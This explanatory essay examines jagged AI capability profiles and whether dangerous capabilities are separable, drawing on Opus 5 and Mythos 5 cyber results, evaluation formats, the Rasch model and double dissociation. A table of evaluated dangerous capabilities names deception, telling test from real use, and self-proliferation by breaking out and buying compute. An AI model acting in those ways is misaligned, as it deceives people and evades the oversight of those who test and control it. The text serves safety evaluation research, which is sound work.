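# Jagged AI capability profiles and whether dangerous capabilities are separable

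## The question and the background it needs

A jagged capability profile is a pattern of results in which one AI system does well on some tasks and badly on others that seem about as hard. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show such profiles both in everyday work and in tests of abilities that could cause severe harm. One example is Claude Opus 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* compares it with Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills that the company offers only to selected organisations. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding security flaws in software but was far behind at exploiting them.

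Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* stresses the difference between vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness, and exploit development, which means turning that weakness into a working attack. Discovery can involve, for instance, reading through code for a line that an attacker could use to corrupt the computer's memory. Anthropic measured both skills with an in-house test, OSS-Fuzz, which gives a model about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects and no hint of where the flaws lie. A model earns 0.2 for crashing a program through a memory error, more for each further degree of control, and 1.0 for taking over what the program does next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, that model scored above zero on 79.4% of targets, against 80% for Mythos 5, but reached the top mark on only 4 targets, against 13. Those last two counts are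 small, but a test on the Firefox browser, which produced far more successes, also put Mythos 5 ahead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so the gap depends partly on the test.

Such a gap might arise because finding flaws and exploiting them are distinct skills, and Mythos 5 is better at one of them. Or exploit development might be the harder task, so that a modest difference in one general ability shows up there but not in the easier work. Choosing between these explanations is part of a broader question, which is whether dangerous capabilities are separable, meaning, roughly, that a model can have, gain or lose one of them without the others. The same question arises for persuasion, help with weapons and an AI system's ability to copy itself to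 new computers.

### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned something about every subject in the collection, all of it stored in one set of weights. Developers can remove texts containing dangerous knowledge from the collection before pretraining.

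Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, reward the answers that human raters prefer, or set it problems whose solutions a computer can check. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, describes a model that works through thousands of mathematics problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer. Reinforcement learning suits programming equally well, because code either passes its tests or fails them. It works less well in philosophy or creative writing, where good and bad answers are harder to tell apart.

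This training process gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Pretraining is broad, so it gives a model some grounding in hacking or persuasion even if no one set out to teach either. Reinforcement learning uses tasks the developer picks, so a model may become very good at those tasks in particular. Whether dangerous capabilities are separable then depends largely on transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on others.

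Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as graduate-level science questions with known answers. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models reach the top of the scale, which is why Anthropic dropped the cyber benchmark CyberGym from its tests of Opus 5. A high score can also mislead, for example when the questions were in the model's training data.

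Many of the tests that matter for safety involve agents. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent pursues a goal over many steps, such as searching the web, running code, reading the error message and trying again. A language model on its own only produces output, so developers add a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results and stores notes for it. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they act, which takes more computing power for each task. A test of an agent therefore measures the model together with its scaffold and the computing power it is allowed, and a weak result may come from any of the three.

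### How researchers test for danger

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) sets out a programme of dangerous-capability evaluations. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes wrote it. It defines extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted against its developer's intentions. A separate alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to do harm. A model that refuses every request for ransomware may still be able to write it, and a capability evaluation measures only that ability. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as incomplete.

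| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in computer systems, write code that exploits them, act effectively inside a network and avoid detection |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict how a lie will affect a person and keep track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
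| Political strategy | Plan for gaining and using influence in situations with many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones, including biological ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when obstacles appear, even in unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones, that have dangerous capabilities |
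| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and know facts about itself and its surroundings |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money, buy computing power and run many other AI systems |

The rows overlap. A model uses cyber-offence both when it breaks out by attacking the software around it and when it raises money for servers through ransomware. Long-horizon planning helps with almost any difficult project, including harmless ones. Shevlane and colleagues left out widely useful abilities, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, although they thought these could be relevant too. They drew up the list to guide testers, so it is not evidence that a model has nine separate abilities. Even the cyber-offence row covers both of the tasks on which Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed.

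Testers use several formats, most of which appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The simplest is the question set. AISI has one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a format from hacking competitions, the model has to get past a security measure and read a secret string of characters, the flag. In a long-form task, the model produces an extended piece of work, such as complete instructions for a laboratory procedure, and graders score it for feasibility.

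A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI builds its ranges with weaknesses that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model starts with a foothold and an objective, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment, and must link attacks across different machines to achieve that objective. A range is easier to attack than a well-guarded company network because no human defenders fight back.

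Other dangers depend on what people do, so testing for them requires human participants. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well a group does a task with a model's help to how well another group does it with perhaps only the internet. Impact studies measure how a model affects its users, for example in a randomised trial on emotional dependence. One Google DeepMind test of manipulation was a game, "Make-me-say", in which the model tries to get an unsuspecting human partner to say a word the researchers chose in advance.

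The test format affects the shape of the profile. A single question may require one piece of knowledge, while a cyber range requires knowledge, planning and recovery from mistakes, and a failure in any of these can end the attempt. AISI does not use every format in every domain. If a model looks strong in biology and weak in cyber-offence, part of the difference may come from testing biology with questions and cyber-offence with a long simulated attack.

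### Distinct skills or a shared core

Some people see the unevenness as evidence that AI has distinct skills. "AI does not have general intelligence," the researcher François Chollet told Metz. "What it has is a lot of different skills." On this view, a model becomes good at what its developers have trained it to do, and its abilities rise together only because companies pay to raise many of them at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this a "contingent" world, where progress on each ability takes its own, unrelated work. AlphaGo, which surpassed all human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. In humans, one skill often predicts similar skills, but Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, points out that this is not true of current AI. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, traces the unevenness partly to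 the tasks themselves: whether anyone can check the result, whether the necessary information fits into text that a model can read, and whether an opponent is trying to make the model fail. Dangerous capabilities also differ in these respects. For example, it is much easier to check whether an exploit works than whether a conversation has permanently changed someone's mind.

Defenders of a shared core think models use one general reasoning ability across many domains. Finding a flaw in a program, planning an experiment and anticipating an objection all require a model to keep track of a goal, draw inferences and correct its own errors. If training strengthens that ability, everything that relies on it improves, including skills nobody wanted. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" world, in which a developer can only raise the one underlying ability. A historical example is that models trained only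 to predict web text overtook specialised programs on a range of language tasks. *How scary is Claude Mythos* applies the idea to hacking, arguing that Anthropic had mostly been making its models smarter and better at coding, and that the dangerous skills emerged incidentally. Shevlane and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that results on dangerous capabilities would often correlate with a model's overall ability. They worried that a developer who saw a rival's results might realise it was falling behind and cut back on safety. On this view, the remaining unevenness is superficial, arising because tasks differ in difficulty and in how familiar their format is, and because testers try harder on some than on others.

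Benchmark scores alone will not easily settle which position is right. Epoch AI observes that, to a first approximation, the scores would look the same either way, because a company working on every skill at once would produce much the same results as a single ability that improves them all. The truth may also lie between the two positions: finding flaws might come with general coding ability, while exploiting them requires separate practice. That would fit the OSS-Fuzz figures rather well.

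### What depends on the answer

Developers already assess dangerous capabilities one at a time. For Opus 5, Anthropic applied separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, and reported on cyber-offence in a separate chapter. This makes sense if the capabilities are separable, because a poor result in biology is then reassuring about biology, however good the model is at coding. A developer could perhaps also remove one dangerous skill, or never train it, without affecting the rest of the model. Separability would also make some of the worst scenarios less likely. Shevlane and colleagues thought that the riskiest cases would combine several dangerous capabilities, so a model that lacks one of them might be unable to cause the harm. They added that a user, hired workers or another AI system could sometimes supply the missing capability.

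If capabilities share a core, one general advance may raise all the dangers together. A company that trains a model to program better would also make it better at hacking, even if it kept every hacking exercise out of the training data. Attempts to remove a single skill would tend either to fail or to damage useful abilities that rely on the same reasoning. Testers could, however, treat a rise in general ability as a warning about dangers that nobody had yet tested for.

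Safeguards outside the model depend less on whether dangerous capabilities are separable. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing the model behind Mythos 5 to the public under another name, Fable 5, with guardrails that send certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. The filters on Opus 5 make a finer distinction, allowing users to search source code for flaws but blocking requests to generate exploits. Such filters sort requests by subject, which they can do even if the allowed and blocked requests draw on the same ability. That ability stays in the weights, so anyone who gets around the filter or steals the model can use it.

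Separability also affects how urgent defensive work is. Toner argues that if progress stays uneven, it is important to push hard now on uses such as cyberdefence and biodefence so that they become some of AI's strengths. If all capabilities advanced together, there would be less reason to hurry, because the next general improvement would also improve defences.

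## What a jagged profile is and how it is measured

People noticed that AI is uneven long before large language models existed. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to Hans Moravec, who pointed out in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for basic perception. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues), a September 2023 working paper that the journal *Organization Science* published in 2026, introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier". The frontier is the limit of what AI can usefully do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a human worker can lie on opposite sides of it.

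Their evidence came from 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 tasks that ranged from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The others worked on a business case. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 after some instruction in how to prompt it.

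On the shoe tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 alone, and 5.9 with GPT-4 plus instruction.

In the business case, the consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in notes from interviews with company insiders, though the spreadsheet looked complete without them. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received instruction. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong.

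The experiment shows that the same model can help people with some tasks and make them do worse on others within one line of work. It is weaker evidence of how jagged GPT-4 was. The researchers had tested the tasks beforehand and adjusted them until they fell on the intended side of the frontier, and only one task lay outside it. They also measured people working with a model, so part of the drop in performance reflects consultants trusting GPT-4 too much. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

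*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes unevenness even within one kind of work. A model can have "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, and a good average score can hide the holes. A small change in the wording of a request can turn success into failure.

### Uneven compared with what?

Whether a profile is jagged depends on what it is compared with. The most common comparison is with human performance, which is implicit in the idea of tasks that "look" equally hard. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", since people find AI jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from their own. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) imagines a bat scientist judging humans by bat standards: "Humans: astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar."

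Models and humans agree to some extent about which tasks are hard. *HUME* (2025) compares their scores on 19 combinations of task and language, taken from tests of how well software captures the meaning of a text. The rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation between the two orders. Agreement on single exam questions seems to be weaker. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models to predict how hard real students had found questions from medical, English and university-entrance exams. The average correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.28. Difficulty measured by which questions the models themselves got wrong matched the students' difficulties even less well.

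A second way to measure jaggedness is to compare a model with other models. By this standard, a model's profile is jagged if it does better than the others on some tasks and worse on others. Weaknesses that all models share do not count, and there may be many of these. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

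A measure of difficulty that depended only on the task, and not on humans or models, would be useful. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) comes closest. It uses written criteria to rate how much of each general capability a task demands, then estimates the level of demand a system can meet. The ratings do not change when better models arrive, but they still depend partly on people, because the capabilities were chosen to be meaningful to humans. The time a task takes also depends on people. Lewis points out that a "two-hour task" could take one hour or four if the people who timed it had been more or less able.

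One set of results can look jagged by one yardstick and smooth by another. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, gave 22 models that can read images six tests designed for children, and compared them with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models did relatively well in vocabulary and mathematics, where two of the commercial ones made no mistakes on the questions analysed. In mental rotation, a child sees a shape and picks which of two others is the same shape turned round. Every model was close to the 50% that guessing would give. Compared with children, then, the best models are very jagged. Compared with one another, the models have no unusual weakness in mental rotation, because they all fail at it. Larger models also tended to do better on the other tests, so a mid-sized model would come out somewhere near the middle on most of them, which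 is a fairly smooth profile. (When everyone is guessing, of course, the test cannot reveal any differences that do exist.)

Comparing a model's dangerous capabilities with those of human experts helps to show whether the model could add to what an attacker can already do. Comparing them with those of other models is more useful for judging separability, because it can show whether one capability has risen without another. A model that is superhuman at chemistry questions and poor at persuasion is jagged by human standards, but if every other model has the same pattern, nobody has yet seen one of these capabilities rise without the other.

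### Profiles and summary scores

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to turn unevenness into a number. Testers first choose what to compare: cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the uses people make of AI in the real world. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result, called a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. Testers cap it, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that a few extreme results do not dominate. The set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and their own standard deviation is the jaggedness index:

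J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the score on task i, and z̄ is the average score. If a model is equally far above humans on every task, or equally far below, J is 0 and the profile counts as smooth.

They illustrate the method with two tests, the mathematics competition AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. It solved 41% of the puzzles, against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. J is therefore 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the puzzles. Its z-scores were 2.29 and 0.47, which give a J of 0.91 and so a less jagged profile.

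The example also shows problems with the index. The human average for AIME, unlike the one for the puzzles, comes from people the paper treats as experts. Against ordinary adults, the mathematics score would presumably be much higher and the profile more jagged. The tests also limit how high a model can score. AIME has 15 questions, so no model can get a z-score above 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles gives only 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would still have a J of about 0.47. Yet a model that passed the cap on every task would get a J of 0, even if it exceeded the cap by much more on some tasks than on others. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later research.

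They also suggest that safety testers watch a model's general floor of ability as well as its peaks, because they think a rising floor makes dangerous peaks more likely. That hypothesis would fit a shared core, but they do not test it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures models against a fixed standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds that standard. It tests ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

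| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5, which several generations of models have since overtaken, scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide such gaps. For example, a developer can let a model reread a long record of earlier work. This makes up for its inability to remember, but it becomes expensive and eventually fails on tasks that last days or weeks.

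The table's ten categories come from studies of how people differ, and AI systems need not divide along the same lines, so the table is not evidence that the ten abilities are separable. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities depend on one another. Advanced mathematics, for example, also requires on-the-spot reasoning, and understanding a film requires hearing, vision and working memory. The total also depends on how the ability scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues give every ability the same weight but accept that other weights would be reasonable. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets a very high score in one area make up for complete failure in another. Using the same test results but a family of averages that penalise weak areas more heavily, Fourati reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (a slightly different starting figure)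 to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

### How one ability can produce a jagged profile

A jagged profile may look like the work of several distinct skills, but a simple calculation shows that a single ability is enough. Suppose that a model has one ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, b. The probability that the model succeeds is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The further its ability exceeds the difficulty, the closer its success rate gets to 100%. This is the Rasch model, a standard tool for scoring exams. Tan and colleagues used versions of it to score the children, and Li and colleagues used it to find out which questions were hard for language models.

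Now take three tasks with difficulties of −1, 2 and 4, and two models with abilities of 1 and 3.

| Task difficulty | Model with θ = 1 | Model with θ = 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 4 | 5% | 27% | 22 points |

Suppose the tasks were a set of biology questions, an exploit development exercise and a cyber range. The models differ only in a single general ability, so a tester would be wrong to conclude that the weaker one had biology knowledge but could not hack, or that the stronger one had improved specifically at exploit development. Uneven scores and uneven progress therefore cannot show whether dangerous capabilities are separable.

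The calculation does not show that real models have only one ability. Some set of task difficulties will always reproduce a single model's scores exactly, so the one-ability explanation tells us nothing unless the difficulties are set independently of those scores. Ratings like those Zhou and colleagues produce might do this. Comparing several models also helps, because the same difficulties must then work for all of them. Under this formula, a model with less ability can never have a better chance on any task than a model with more. Finding two models whose ranking reverses between tasks is therefore a better test of the explanation than finding an uneven profile.

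The formula also predicts that the ratio between two models' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) should be the same on every task, however hard. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 do not fit this well. Mythos 5's odds of finding a flaw on OSS-Fuzz were only about 1.04 times those of Opus 5, but its odds of a full takeover were more than three times as high. This is weak evidence for a second skill, because the takeover counts are small and both models may already have found nearly all the flaws there were to find, which would hide any difference between them.

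Unevenness can also arise when a model has only partly learned a necessary step. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies this in an artificial task where the researchers know every step. A network has to predict the next in a series of boards of records. Each prediction requires a sum calculated from the current board and information carried over from earlier ones. The network learned to calculate some sums better than others, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. Researchers rarely know which steps a large language model needs, so they cannot easily trace its failures this way.

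### The problem of scale

Even if testers agree on a measure, they may not be able to say how large a gap is. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals like a thermometer's, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Reliability also matters more for some tasks than others. The last fraction of a percent may be what counts for an autopilot, while an AI that made scientific breakthroughs might transform the world even if it usually failed.

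More sophisticated measures have the same problem. The research organisation METR publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If equal differences in minutes were equal differences in capability, that update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a sign that minutes are the wrong unit.

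Formulas like the one above produce a scale with regular steps, but the steps come from the choice of curve. Epoch AI uses a similar S-shaped curve to combine many benchmarks into one index, and Lewis notes that a straight line with flat ends fits its data just as well. Under the strict Rasch model, one unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. But the scale still measures a tendency to answer test questions correctly, and nobody knows how that relates to the ability the test was meant to measure.

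The choice of scale can change which dangerous capability appears to have grown faster. Suppose that an old model scores 50% in cyber-offence and 88% in biology, and a new one scores 73% and 98%. The new model has improved more in cyber-offence when measured in percentage points (23 against 10), but more in biology when measured in the units of the Rasch formula (2 against 1). Nothing in the scores favours either scale. The apparent mismatch between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also depends on the scale, since it relies on odds being the right way to compare easy tasks with hard ones.

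The jaggedness index is also affected, because it treats one standard deviation in mathematics as equal to one in visual reasoning. Rankings are safer because stretching the scale doesn't change them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes profiles that rank a system against a sample of people on each of ten mental faculties, with results such as "better than 99% of the sample at reasoning". These rankings stop being informative once a model beats everyone in the sample.

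Lewis's argument still allows testers to rank models within a single test. A model that outscores another at exploit development is probably better at it, though nobody can say by how much. Testers can also record whether a model has passed a particular milestone, such as completing a whole attack on a simulated network. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking such milestones directly instead of combining them into one number.

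## What it means for two capabilities to be separable

Two capabilities can be separable in several senses, and evidence for one sense may not apply to another. A developer who wants a model that can code but not hack needs to know whether training or editing can remove hacking while leaving ordinary coding intact. A tester who wants to predict hacking scores from coding scores only needs to know whether the two rise and fall together across models. The table lists five senses, using as examples the two skills on which Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed.

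| Sense | A and B are separable if | Example: finding flaws and exploiting them |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Across many models, scores on A vary independently of scores on B | Models that are good at finding flaws are no likelier than others to be good at exploiting them |
| Temporal | Models acquire A before B | One generation of models finds flaws, and only a later one exploits them |
| By training | Training can raise A and leave B where it was | Practice at finding flaws does not improve a model's exploits |
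| By removal | A developer can delete A and leave B intact | After an edit, a model can no longer write exploits but still finds flaws |
| In use | A can do harm without B | A model that only finds flaws is enough for an attacker to cause damage |

All of these senses except the statistical one have a direction, so capability A may be able to exist without capability B even though B cannot exist without A.

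### Hard cases

Correlated scores do not show that two skills are linked inside a model. Suppose that two skills have nothing in common, but only rich companies can afford the training data for either. Their models will do well on both and everyone else's on neither, so the scores will be correlated. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, face a similar problem. Davies (2010) points out in *Double Dissociation* that two abilities may fail together only because they depend on neighbouring tissue that the same injury destroyed. A lack of correlation can also mislead. If every model is guessing, as in the mental rotation test described earlier, the scores don't reflect real differences in skill.

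The temporal sense of separability is easy to satisfy and shows little about which capabilities depend on which. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models from four families through pretraining and tested saved copies of each on 91 small tasks. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and the other 38 combined simple steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They dated each skill to the first copy that passed a fixed level of accuracy. The models acquired the skills in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late.

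A chained task usually appeared no earlier than its parts, but in 19 of 76 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 cases before both. The models also agreed much less on the order when Liu and colleagues counted a skill as acquired once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. And a shared core would produce a fixed order, because a model with a single ability that grows during training will pass the easy tasks before the hard ones.

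Separability by training may hold in only one direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with reinforcement learning on one of four fields at a time. The model's mathematics improved whichever field it was trained on, but its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly with training in those fields. A developer could therefore improve this model's mathematics without much improving its logic, but not the reverse. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar divide. Mathematics, coding and science improved with training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved little. Those last three were also rarer in the pretraining data, so training in other fields may mostly have brought out abilities the models had already learned in pretraining.

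The results vary between experiments, however. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematical training improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. Some of these losses are superficial. Training on code made one model's answers so rigid in format that the marking software had trouble finding its answers to other kinds of question. Whether one skill improves alone therefore depends on the model, the training data and the marking, as well as on the skills.

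Arithmetic and algebra are the standard hard case for removal. People learn arithmetic first, and a model might too, so the two are separable in time. But removing arithmetic also removes algebra, because a model that cannot subtract 3 or divide by 2 will not reliably solve 2x + 3 = 11. Removing algebra could leave arithmetic intact.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues split some of a model's weights into components, estimated how much its predictions depended on each one across a wide range of text, and deleted those with little general influence. The edited model kept only 3–16% of its ability to recite memorised passages and 66–74% of its score in mathematics, but 95–106% of its score in logical reasoning. One question asked how many sheep three cities had in total. The edited model worked out the three numbers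 correctly and wrote down the same sum as the original model, 20 + 80 + 160, but added it up to 220 instead of 260. A marker would conclude from the working that the model's reasoning had survived, but from the answer alone that the edit had destroyed its ability to solve the problem.

Whether two capabilities are separable in use depends on people and circumstances as well as on the model. An attacker who already knows how to write exploits can do harm with a model that only finds flaws, while a beginner may need help with both. Two capabilities might therefore rest on the same mechanism and still be separable in use, because a person can supply whichever one the model refuses to provide. With biological and chemical weapons, much of the difficulty lies outside the model. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*,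 the report's experts remain unsure how much AI's abilities in this area increase the real risk, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long tried to infer the structure of the mind from uneven performance. When an injury impairs one ability and spares another, they call the pattern a dissociation. Davies traces the modern reasoning to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 considered what to conclude if damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. The region might deal with sight and not touch, or it might deal with both, and sight might be easier to disrupt.

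Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which Teuber discussed, show that a difference in difficulty can make damage affect one task and spare another. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, wherever the damage was, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. This doesn't imply that rats have separate systems for hard and easy mazes. The psychologist Tim Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact, meaning that both tasks draw on one resource and the more demanding task suffers first when it runs short. The one-ability explanation of a jagged profile likewise attributes the unevenness to differences in difficulty between tasks.

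Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the reverse pattern. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain it, because the task that one patient does worse on is the one that the other does better on.

In the 1960s, the leading view was that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not retain new events. This fitted the theory, because long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs and something more. Elizabeth Warrington then told Shallice about KF, a patient who could recall only the first of two digits but committed new material to long-term memory normally. Shallice replied that this was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two cases moved opinion towards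 theories with another route into long-term memory.

Shallice later showed that even opposite patterns are not always enough to establish that two capabilities are separable. Suppose that patient A has moderate damage and scores 90% on task X and 60% on task Y, while patient B has severe damage and scores 10% and 30%. Each patient does better on a different task, but A outscores B on both. A single resource can explain all four scores if performance on X holds up well under moderate damage and collapses under severe damage. Ruling out that explanation requires comparing the patients on each task and finding that A outscores B on X and B outscores A on Y.

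Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two patients who cross over in this way. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. No single resource can produce that pattern if having more of it never makes performance worse.

### A double dissociation without modules

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed that cases like CAV and PW can occur without separate brain modules for abstract and concrete words. A module here is a part that does one job and that an injury can destroy independently. Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that pronounces words by first working out their meaning. Signals pass from units that represent letters, through a hidden layer, to units that represent features of meaning. This gives a rough first guess, which a loop of "clean-up"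 connections then refines. The network uses both sets of connections for every word.

Davies reports that removing 20% of the connections between the letters and the hidden layer severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units did more harm to concrete words. This happened because concrete words had more features of meaning, which the loop could often use to correct a poor first guess. Abstract words had fewer features, so they depended more on the first guess being right.

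Bullinaria accepts these results and objects only to calling the two sets of connections modules. The sets contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, and whether that makes them modules depends on how one defines the term. For someone who wants to remove a capability, it matters more that each set served both kinds of word, so no part of the network held only the abstract words and could be deleted to remove them.

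*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with a simpler network that had no hidden layer. The researchers made 100 simulated patients by removing between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks showed the opposite. The same kind of damage to the same set of connections therefore produced both halves of a double dissociation.

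*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) argues that performance after damage varies between networks along a bell curve, and that apparent double dissociations can come from its two tails. A researcher who examines enough cases and reports the two most extreme ones could find a double dissociation almost anywhere.

Researchers have since applied the method to large language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted damage can isolate circuits for distinct language functions, such as grammatical fluency, but that the resulting impairments are highly entangled. This is roughly what one would expect if the functions had some parts of their own but shared many others.

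Double dissociations remain useful as evidence. Davies argues that they work like other scientific evidence, by making some explanations more plausible than others, and that they were never supposed to prove that modules exist. But Chater, who has also studied damaged networks, thinks that double dissociation fails as a general method for uncovering the mind's structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits.

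### What rankings of models can show

The same logic applies to AI models, with general ability in place of the resource that an injury reduces. If a single ability drives every score, and more of it never lowers a score, then all models must rank in the same order on every task, apart from ties and chance. This holds for any such curve relating ability to success, not just the Rasch formula, so comparing rankings avoids the problem of scale.

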